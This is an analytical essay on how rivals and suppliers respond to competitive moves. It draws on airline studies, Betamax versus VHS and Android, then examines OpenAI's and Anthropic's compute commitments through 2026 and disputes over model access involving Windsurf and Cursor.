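A move that is hard to reverse can deter rivals from responding, but publicity can make a response more likely. In *The role of irreversibilities in competitive interaction*, Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues (2002) divided a move's irreversibility into internal commitment, which comes from the organization's inertia, and public commitment, which comes from the move's exposure. They found that airlines were less likely to respond to moves with strong internal commitment, took longer when they did respond, and matched the move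 less often. Public commitment had the opposite effect on all three. The results for public commitment may reflect airlines publicizing their most important moves, which rivals would have answered anyway.

If the same holds for AI, a developer that needs more computing power would do better to sign the contract quietly. In theory, some publicity helps, because a commitment can't deter a rival that hasn't heard of it. The airline results suggest telling the rivals the developer wants to deter, without making a public announcement, though a developer that also wants to impress investors may be reluctant to do this.

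### How Betamax lost to VHS

These studies all examine firms that responded separately. The best-known case of an early leader losing to a group comes from the video recorder industry. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes it.

In 1974, Sony showed its Betamax home video recorder to other manufacturers, including its Japanese competitors Matsushita and JVC and the American television maker RCA, hoping they would adopt the format. Sony was already preparing its factory and wasn't willing to change the design much. It expected a finished product to persuade the others to follow. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, with cassettes that recorded for one hour.

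JVC, half owned by Matsushita, was much smaller than Sony. It had been working on its own home recorder since 1971. Before launching VHS in the autumn of 1976, JVC showed prototypes to other manufacturers, listened to their suggestions, and offered to supply finished machines for them to sell under their own names. By early 1977, Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi had joined JVC. Sony had signed up Toshiba and Sanyo.

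A VHS cassette held two hours of video. Sony matched that within months, but RCA wanted to fit a whole football game on a tape. Matsushita agreed to build RCA a four-hour VHS machine, which RCA began selling in 1977 for about $300 less than Sony's machine.

The Betamax-type recorders' share of production fell from 61 percent in 1976 to 56 percent in 1977, 40 percent in 1978 and about a quarter by 1983. Production of these recorders still grew over those years because the whole market was growing much faster. Video rental then made Betamax less attractive, since shops preferred to stock tapes that most of their customers could play. Sony began selling VHS recorders in 1988.

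### How much of this was Sony's doing?

The companies behind VHS were a full rival coalition because they pooled a technology, factories and sales networks, and this limited Sony. It is less clear whether Sony provoked them to form it.

Sony's conduct may have influenced which format other manufacturers chose, but it didn't cause VHS to exist, since JVC had started work four years before Betamax went on sale. Matsushita's choice mattered most because it was the largest of these manufacturers. Its stake in JVC gave it a reason to prefer VHS, but it had also backed a third format of its own, so its choice wasn't settled in advance. Sony might have won its support by bringing it an unfinished design and accepting changes. The three companies had done something similar in 1970, when they agreed on a common format for the larger U-matic recorder.

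Recording time explains RCA's choice better than any resentment of Sony does, because an American network film or football game didn't fit on a one-hour tape. But the two explanations overlap, since Sony could have lengthened the tape before launch if it had been less committed to its design. By the time Sony caught up on recording time, several manufacturers had already chosen a format.

Toshiba and Sanyo made Betamax machines under license from Sony, although people often say Sony lost to VHS because it refused to license the format. The difference was that JVC and Matsushita were readier to build machines for other brands. A company without its own recorder could then start selling VHS almost at once, without first risking money on a factory.

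Matsushita's manufacturing capacity made these offers worth having. The company could produce in large volumes at low cost, which let RCA undercut Sony. Without Matsushita, JVC would probably have had trouble supplying so many partners, even with the same format and the same friendly approach.

None of the partners seems to have given up profitable business to hurt Sony. They chose the machine that looked easier to sell, as any manufacturer would have. The case that Sony provoked the coalition is therefore fairly weak, and weaker than the case that it made the coalition easier to build. Waiting might not have helped Sony, since JVC would have finished VHS anyway and Sony would have lost its year alone in the market. Refusing to change the design before the launch looks like a bigger mistake than launching early.

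### When the strong firm builds the coalition

Sometimes a powerful company organizes the coalition. Google was already one of the most valuable companies in the world when, on 5 November 2007, it and 33 other companies announced the Open Handset Alliance to develop Android, a free operating system for mobile phones. Members included the phone makers Samsung, Motorola, LG and HTC, chip companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, and network operators such as T-Mobile and Sprint.

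In 2005, two years before Apple started selling the iPhone, Google bought the small company that created Android. Google was probably more worried about Microsoft than Apple at the time, because Microsoft might come to control phone software as it controlled software for personal computers. Google made its money from advertising next to search results, so it stood to lose if another company could decide which search engine people used on their phones. The iPhone changed Android's design and probably made it more urgent, but Google would have needed a system like it anyway.

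The operators had a more direct grievance. In the United States, Apple sold the iPhone only through AT&T, so T-Mobile and Sprint couldn't offer it. AT&T wasn't a founding member of the alliance. The exclusive deal may well have helped recruit allies against Apple, although operators wanted phones to sell anyway.

In the laboratory games, weaker players usually left the strongest one out because it asked for too much. Google asked phone makers for no license fee, and in 2007 it didn't make phones itself, so in Walt's terms it was powerful but not near. Google did want control, and alliance members agreed not to split Android into incompatible versions. When Google agreed to buy Motorola's phone business in 2011, it became a competitor to its own partners. Samsung, meanwhile, kept developing other operating systems as an ordinary hedge.

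By 2013, Android ran on about four in five new smartphones, but Apple still earned much of the industry's profit. A coalition can therefore win most of a market and still leave its rival no worse off than if the rival had held back. Apple might have sold more phones by licensing its software and signing up every operator from the start, but it would have had to share the revenue and some of the control.

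### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of the companies in these cases were clearly on one side. Matsushita's half ownership of JVC was unusual, and it aligned the two companies against Sony. In AI, a supplier such as Nvidia owns stakes in several competing companies, so it is unlikely to join a coalition against any of them. It could also pass on what it learns about one customer's plans, or ease a conflict between two companies it partly owns.

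AI products also don't last as long as products in these other industries. VHS took about two years to overtake Betamax and then stayed in use for decades. The first Android phone went on sale almost a year after Google announced the alliance. Over a similar period, an AI developer may replace its best model several times, so a coalition formed to beat a particular model would probably release its product too late. Developers have more reason to pool effort on things that last longer, such as chip supply, shared technical standards and laws. Quick responses by single firms, like the airlines' fare cuts, should be more relevant to AI.

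The largest difference is how much AI developers commit to spend. Anthropic has committed to cloud purchases equal to more than 14 years of its revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, though the real burden is smaller because revenue was growing fast. An airline that regrets a route can move the plane elsewhere, so the airline studies don't cover moves nearly this hard to reverse.

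## How rivals and suppliers responded to OpenAI's compute contracts

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI announced agreements for more computing power than any AI developer had tried to buy before. Memory prices then soared, Microsoft and Nvidia invested in Anthropic, and Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, rented a whole data center to Anthropic. Suppliers had good commercial reasons for nearly all of this, and some of OpenAI's agreements were much less firm than they sounded, so these events don't necessarily show a coalition forming against the biggest buyer.

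### What OpenAI signed in 2025

Some of the agreements are stated in dollars and others in gigawatts of electrical power the chips will draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The memory agreements are stated in wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.

| Date (2025) | Partner | Size | Term | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Contract, exit terms undisclosed |
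| 22 September | Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI | First gigawatt due in late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| 1 October | Samsung and SK Hynix | Up to 900,000 memory wafers a month | By 2029 | Letters of intent |
| 6 October | AMD | 6 gigawatts | From late 2026 | Contract, no dollar total |
| 13 October | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Term sheet |
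| 28 October | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Undisclosed | Contract, exit terms undisclosed |
| 3 November | Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services | Seven years | Contract, exit terms undisclosed |

The three cloud contracts total $588 billion. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Reconciling the two figures requires putting a price on the gigawatts, including those covered only by a letter of intent. It also risks counting the same gigawatt twice, since a data center that Oracle builds for OpenAI may hold chips from the Nvidia deal.

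In a letter of intent, two parties state that they plan to negotiate a contract, and either can usually withdraw. In theory, a commitment deters rivals only if backing out would harm whoever made it, so OpenAI's letters with Nvidia and memory suppliers should not have deterred rivals. The letters could still alarm other buyers, who could not know how much of the supply OpenAI would end up taking.

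Suppliers first responded by competing for OpenAI's business. AMD, which sells far fewer AI processors than Nvidia, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI gains that right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

### The memory shortage

The memory was for Stargate, the data center project OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. It was DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* compares the 900,000 wafers with a world capacity of about 2.25 million a month in 2025. This compares a future maximum with present capacity, since Stargate would need that many wafers only by 2029, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. If capacity kept growing at the 8.7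 percent that analysts expected for 2025, OpenAI's share in 2029 would be about 29 percent, still a large share for one customer.

Memory prices rose steeply after OpenAI signed the letters. In Tokyo's electronics district, a 32-gigabyte memory product that cost about 17,000 yen in mid-October soon cost more than 47,000. Samsung raised some server memory prices by up to 60 percent in November. Other big buyers also rushed to secure memory. In October, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron, an American memory maker, that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people briefed on the talks. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for supplies.

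The order of events is consistent with a response to OpenAI's contracts, but the DRAM shortage had begun well before October 2025. Suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, three to eight weeks in July 2025 and two to four weeks in October. Most of that decline came before OpenAI signed anything. Memory makers had been moving production to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind that supplies data to AI processors, and phasing out an older type of DRAM just as businesses began replacing old computers. Prices in some parts of the market had been rising since February.

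Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI's letters were the reason for the orders. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters, and Google, Amazon and Meta didn't respond. Any company building data centers while memory stocks ran down would have placed large orders anyway. Offering to pay any price is more unusual, but a report that one customer might take 40 percent of world output gives others a reason to do it. The letters probably made rivals order sooner and negotiate less over price.

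The four companies matched OpenAI individually, without forming a coalition, and bid against one another for Micron's output as much as against OpenAI. The security dilemma fits fairly well here, since each buyer's attempt to protect itself left less supply for the others.

The memory makers gained most. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October, and nothing stopped it or Samsung from selling to OpenAI's competitors. New factories for ordinary memory wouldn't open until 2027 or 2028, partly because the makers feared demand would collapse before they finished building. This delay would protect a buyer that had secured its supply at a fixed price, but one with only a letter of intent might have pushed up the price of memory it still had to buy.

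### Microsoft and Nvidia invest in Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia, two of OpenAI's most important partners, announced a deal with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and could contract for up to another gigawatt of capacity. It would use Nvidia's processors, and Microsoft's cloud customers would get access to Claude.

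Microsoft and Nvidia's deal with Anthropic came two weeks after the last of OpenAI's big contracts and three weeks after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their own agreement. The revision is the more likely trigger. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and became free to pursue the most advanced AI with other partners. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* says the revision "opened up the playing field." OpenAI signed with Amazon within a week, and Microsoft then partnered with Anthropic.

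OpenAI's demand for computing may have contributed indirectly to Microsoft's shift toward Anthropic. OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft would build for it, so it had reason to seek a looser agreement, which also gave Microsoft more freedom. However, some of that shift came before the contract changed, since Microsoft was already offering Claude in its Copilot assistants.

Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia seems to have given up anything by investing. Microsoft stood to receive $6 in sales for each dollar it invested, before the cost of providing the service, and it acquired a stake in a fast-growing company. "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Microsoft also kept its large stake in OpenAI and the $250 billion contract. Nvidia gained a customer that had relied heavily on chips from Google and Amazon.

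That makes the deal a hedge and only weak evidence that the two meant to hold OpenAI back. It could still hurt OpenAI, which lost an advantage when Microsoft's customers could choose Claude as easily as ChatGPT's models. Anthropic was hedging too, since it added Microsoft as a supplier while saying that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider.

### Plans that shrank

Some of what OpenAI had announced didn't happen as planned. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's latest funding round, compared with the $100 billion in its letter of intent. In March, Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped a plan to expand their main Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from about 1.2 gigawatts to about 2, after slow talks over financing and changes in what OpenAI wanted. The original campus went ahead, and Crusoe, which was developing it, soon announced a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene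 for Microsoft.

It is unclear how much of the memory ever became firm orders. If very little did, OpenAI's letters may have raised its rivals' costs cheaply, but they would also have raised its own and given it no protection.

Abilene also shows why it's hard to lock rivals out with a plan that depends on someone else's money. Once a buyer steps back, the next customer can use the same land, power connection and developer. OpenAI benefited this way in 2024, when it took capacity intended for Musk, according to a PitchBook analyst in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

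### Musk rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic

Musk's company built its own data center, Colossus 1, in Memphis that year to train Grok. On 6 May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The data center held more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and could supply over 300 megawatts within a month. Anthropic badly needed more capacity. Amodei said its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten times.

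Many people saw Anthropic's deal with Elon Musk as his revenge on Sam Altman. Axios quoted Ben Pouladian, a market researcher, as saying, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner." Jones (2026), in *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*, wrote that Musk was "sticking it to" Altman while the two fought in court.

SpaceX's finances explain the lease at least as well. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and idle processors might have forced it to write off billions of dollars. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst's estimate that the lease would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit, because the building and chips were already paid for. The estimate was far too low. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed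 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II nearby. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years.

A feud can still decide who gets the chips when several companies want them. If OpenAI and Anthropic would both have paid the market price, Musk lost no money by choosing Anthropic, and he may still have wanted to hurt Altman. But a lease that lost him no money can be explained without that motive, particularly since SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

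The case that OpenAI's 2025 contracts provoked the lease is even weaker. Musk's quarrel with Altman began years before them, and he had spare chips because too few people used Grok. The strongest link perhaps dates from 2024. If losing capacity to OpenAI pushed Musk to build his own data center, OpenAI helped create the supply that later rescued its main competitor. But Musk wanted to train large models anyway and would have needed to get the chips somewhere.

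SpaceX kept a good deal of power over Anthropic, its new customer. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg notes that it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. Musk may not need one, because the May contracts let either side leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Gene Munster, an investor, put the chance that the deal would still exist in two years at 80 percent.

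The value of the agreements rose from a maximum of $84.5 billion in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September to a maximum of $120.5 billion in the version published in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as expecting to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026.

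### Anthropic commits $900 billion

By then Anthropic was making commitments on a scale that only OpenAI had seemed to reach. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It then signed about $245 billion more in minimum commitments, including leases.

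Published totals vary widely because they count different things:

- $518 billion is what Anthropic expected at least to spend with six partners, as of the September draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, says about 80 percent of it was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.
- $807 billion is an outside estimate by MarketWatch that adds firm commitments to spending that might never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out.
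- $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, from its amended prospectus of 10 November. It was $895.4 billion eight days earlier.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has another $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements with no fixed dollar commitment. Most of that is probably for Google's TPU chips, since Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs outside the total.

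Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The remaining $682 billion or so, about 76 percent, had no such way out, though Anthropic could still leave some of those contracts if a supplier seriously breached them.

The contracts differ a lot. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, updated where TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* gives newer ones.

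| Supplier | Amount | Kind of figure | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Rent on leased chips, before interest | Five years from each delivery | Only on default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Minimum | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | Minimum | May 2033 | Only on breach or for undelivered capacity |
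| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Maximum | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Maximum | 2033 | Only on breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Expected spending | 2034 | Yes, for $34.9 billion of it |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Estimate | Undisclosed | Only if AMD breaches |

The first four total about $440 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference in cash if it spends less than the contract's minimum. Anthropic's Google contract works the same way.

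The SpaceX deal has a similar headline value to the Google one but binds Anthropic much less. Suppose SpaceX delivers everything in December 2026 and Anthropic gives notice at the end of March 2027, when the last initial period ends. Anthropic would then owe seven months at $3.1 billion a month, or about $22 billion, on top of whatever it had already paid. That $22 billion is under a fifth of the deal's $120.5 billion headline value. SpaceX can leave under the same clause, so Anthropic has also secured much less compute than it seems.

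Lambda, a smaller cloud company, failed to secure the lease on a building in time, which allowed either Lambda or Anthropic to cancel their $34.9 billion contract. Anthropic said it didn't currently intend to cancel, presumably because it still needed the chips.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI provoked. In its prospectus, Anthropic explains its contracts by saying that computing power will limit how much AI the industry can supply. Its customers were already running into usage limits, so it had ample reason to buy more whatever OpenAI did. But in a shortage, a buyer that waits may lose capacity to others, and OpenAI's contracts made waiting look riskier. OpenAI probably affected how early and for how long Anthropic committed more than whether it expanded.

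### Suppliers on both sides

Anthropic's suppliers also invested in it. When the company went public on 19 November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in a separate $26 billion sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven make chips or sell computing power. AMD had promised OpenAI some of its own shares, and a year later it promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Nvidia and Microsoft were investors in both developers.

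Suppliers also lend money or guarantee debts so that Anthropic can buy from them. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion installments that depend on Anthropic reaching computing capacity targets. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of what Anthropic still owes, Broadcom covers the difference, which could cost it up to about $43 billion.

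Broadcom also designs chips with OpenAI, so, like Nvidia, it has little reason to join a coalition against either developer, at least while both are paying it. Trouble at one developer could affect the other through a shared supplier.

Suppliers have reason to keep several developers in business, even if they own no shares in them. If OpenAI became the only large buyer, it could demand lower prices from Nvidia or Microsoft. Supporting Anthropic limits OpenAI's bargaining power much as a coalition would, but each supplier can do it alone and profit from it.

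### Where OpenAI stood in late 2026

OpenAI's position was harder to measure because it hadn't published a prospectus. In February 2026, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending through 2030. Anthropic's $900.9 billion includes $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI's figure for roughly the same years was about a third larger, but it was a plan, while most of Anthropic's was under contract.

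OpenAI kept signing contracts even as other plans shrank. In February, it expanded its Amazon agreement by $100 billion over eight years. In November, it hired TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses only AMD chips, to supply 457 megawatts for six years. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reports that the first capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, and that neither company gave a price. The contract covers about 8 percent of OpenAI's 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD. A year after that agreement was announced, OpenAI was still choosing which companies would run the chips.

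Relative to sales, OpenAI may have been stretched further than Anthropic. Its $600 billion plan was 12 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November, while Anthropic's $451.6 billion was less than seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The comparison is rough because the two companies count revenue differently and OpenAI could probably abandon some of its plans without penalty.

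Rivals' responses had mainly kept Anthropic from running short of chips, and none of this suggests that they had left OpenAI short. If OpenAI had hoped to win by having more computing power than anyone else could get, that hope had mostly failed by late 2026. But OpenAI would have needed a great deal of computing power just to serve its users, so buying less in 2025 might have left it worse off.

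### What a shortfall in demand would do

Anthropic's filings can be used to estimate roughly how fixed payments would affect a developer whose sales disappoint. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its other costs therefore took about 49 percent of revenue, leaving about 51 cents of each dollar to pay for computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion.

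Anthropic's commitments require it to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The table shows what would be left at different growth rates, assuming other costs stay at 49 percent of revenue and Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Available for computing | After paying $70.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67.8 billion | $34.4 billion | −$36.3 billion |
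| 20% | $109.2 billion | $55.3 billion | −$15.4 billion |
| 31% | $139.4 billion | $70.6 billion | About zero |
| 47% | $194.6 billion | $98.6 billion | +$27.9 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Growth could slow to about 31 percent a quarter before the company would have to start using its savings.

A company that paid only for the computing it used would be much safer. If Anthropic's computing bill stayed at 55 percent of revenue, as in the first half, a year without growth would cost it $2.9 billion, compared with $36.3 billion under fixed payments. But fixed contracts pay off more when demand is strong, because the bill doesn't rise with revenue. The last row of the table overstates this benefit, since growth that fast would probably require more capacity than the contracts supply.

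One bad year wouldn't ruin Anthropic. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $107.3 billion was raised in November, nearly all of which went to the company. The later years are more dangerous. About $381 billion more falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If revenue were still at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would fall short by about $83 billion a year, and its cash would last roughly two and a half years after the first bad year.

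Anthropic could reduce its obligations by ending the contracts that allow it. Ending the SpaceX deal would save about $37 billion a year, if the $900.9 billion total includes those payments in full. Anthropic may also cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, the supplier it owes. The interest rate is normally 9 percent, but it rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which is when it would most need to borrow. Broadcom may then also be able to convert the notes into shares at 15 percent below the market price.

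Anthropic could rent out spare chips, as SpaceX did, only if other companies wanted them. OpenAI might want them if it were taking Anthropic's customers, because it would then need more capacity. If demand fell across the industry, every developer would have idle chips and rents would collapse. Much of Anthropic's capacity also consists of TPUs, which fewer companies know how to use than Nvidia's processors. UA.News cites a credit analyst who considers TPUs riskier to lease again.

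Buying too little capacity in advance is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to its prospectus. It ended the quarter with an operating loss of $567 million. It would have made a small operating profit if long contracts had supplied the same capacity for 12 percent less.

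Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that a developer could lose customers to competitors if it had too little computing capacity, and might not earn enough to pay for its capacity if it had too much. He said Anthropic planned for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expected to exceed about nine times in ten.

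## Cutting off access and forming industry alliances

A developer short of computing power has to choose which customers to serve, and some of those customers compete with it. For example, companies that make coding tools pay to use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell coding tools too. Anthropic and OpenAI have each cut off a rival's access or threatened to. They have also joined the same industry groups, sometimes within months of a dispute.

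### Anthropic restricts Windsurf

Windsurf made a code editor that let developers use Claude and other models to write software. In April 2025, news reports said OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May, it didn't give Windsurf direct access to them. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic was also withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

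Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. He also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) suggests another motive, since Anthropic was starting to sell its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the developers Windsurf wanted. But Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, another code editor that competed with Claude Code, so Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI is the better explanation.

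Windsurf bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other hosts, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini. It had released its own coding models a few weeks earlier, but many of its users still wanted Claude. In July the sale to OpenAI fell through, reportedly because of a disagreement over Microsoft's rights to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license that technology and hire Mohan and some of his engineers, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf regained full access to Claude under its new owner.

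Anthropic probably lost little by restricting access. It lost some of Windsurf's business for about six weeks, at a time when it had more demand than it could serve. Google ended up with the engineers, but that had more to do with the dispute with Microsoft than with Anthropic.

### OpenAI and xAI lose access to Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude's coding tools, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

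OpenAI had little need for another supplier. It released GPT-5 on 7 August and kept developing Codex, its own coding tool. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier in the summer.

xAI was more dependent on Claude. Its engineers used Cursor to help develop their own models, and Cursor in turn ran on Claude. According to Brookings, Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. In a message to staff that journalists obtained, xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote that the loss would hurt productivity but would push the company to develop its own coding product and models.

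Wu's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a move provoked a response, because it was given to employees, with no public audience to impress. But xAI had strong reasons to build a coding product anyway, since coding was one of the most profitable uses of AI and Grok had few users. Anthropic's decision probably made the project more urgent.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed to partner with Cursor. The investor Tunguz described the deal as a $10 billion collaboration with an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor had about $2 billion of annualized revenue and many loyal users, but it relied on models from companies that sold competing products, and it lacked the computing power to train better models of its own. SpaceX had chips, but its Grok model had lost much of its popularity.

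Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. On 8 July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with Cursor, and offered it on every Cursor plan, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August.

Cursor had begun to reduce its dependence on suppliers before any of them threatened to cut it off, releasing its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf that summer may have influenced the decision, but a company that pays competitors for its most important input would want a cheaper alternative anyway.

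### OpenAI gives notice, then changes its mind

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the last day and said it wouldn't provide any future models in the meantime, including its upcoming Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it made the decision because Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the social network, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on the output of another, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains.

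Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for the business, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic and that the companies were talking. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, but Cursor did offer alternatives, including Claude, Gemini and its own models.

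On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. The companies haven't published those protections, and *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) reports that they didn't disclose the financial terms.

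The cut-off never happened, so Cursor kept the models it already had. Its main loss was probably about three months without Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

### What OpenAI wanted from Cursor

OpenAI's distrust of Musk was well founded, but it doesn't fully explain the plan. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or installing its Codex extension, so some of the output would have reached SpaceX's software anyway. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that paying OpenAI directly wouldn't have worked for autocomplete or cloud agents.

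IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), written before the reversal, argues that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. It also predicts that the withdrawal would push coding companies to tie their tools more closely to particular models. SpaceX was already doing this, having trained Grok with Cursor months before OpenAI gave notice.

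OpenAI would have given up little revenue by leaving Cursor. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between 14 August and 30 September, a pace of about $4.6 billion a year. If Cursor paid half of that to model suppliers and OpenAI received 5 percent of those payments, OpenAI would lose about $115 million a year, or 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue. Some Cursor users would also have kept paying OpenAI directly. A loss this small is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to hurt SpaceX.

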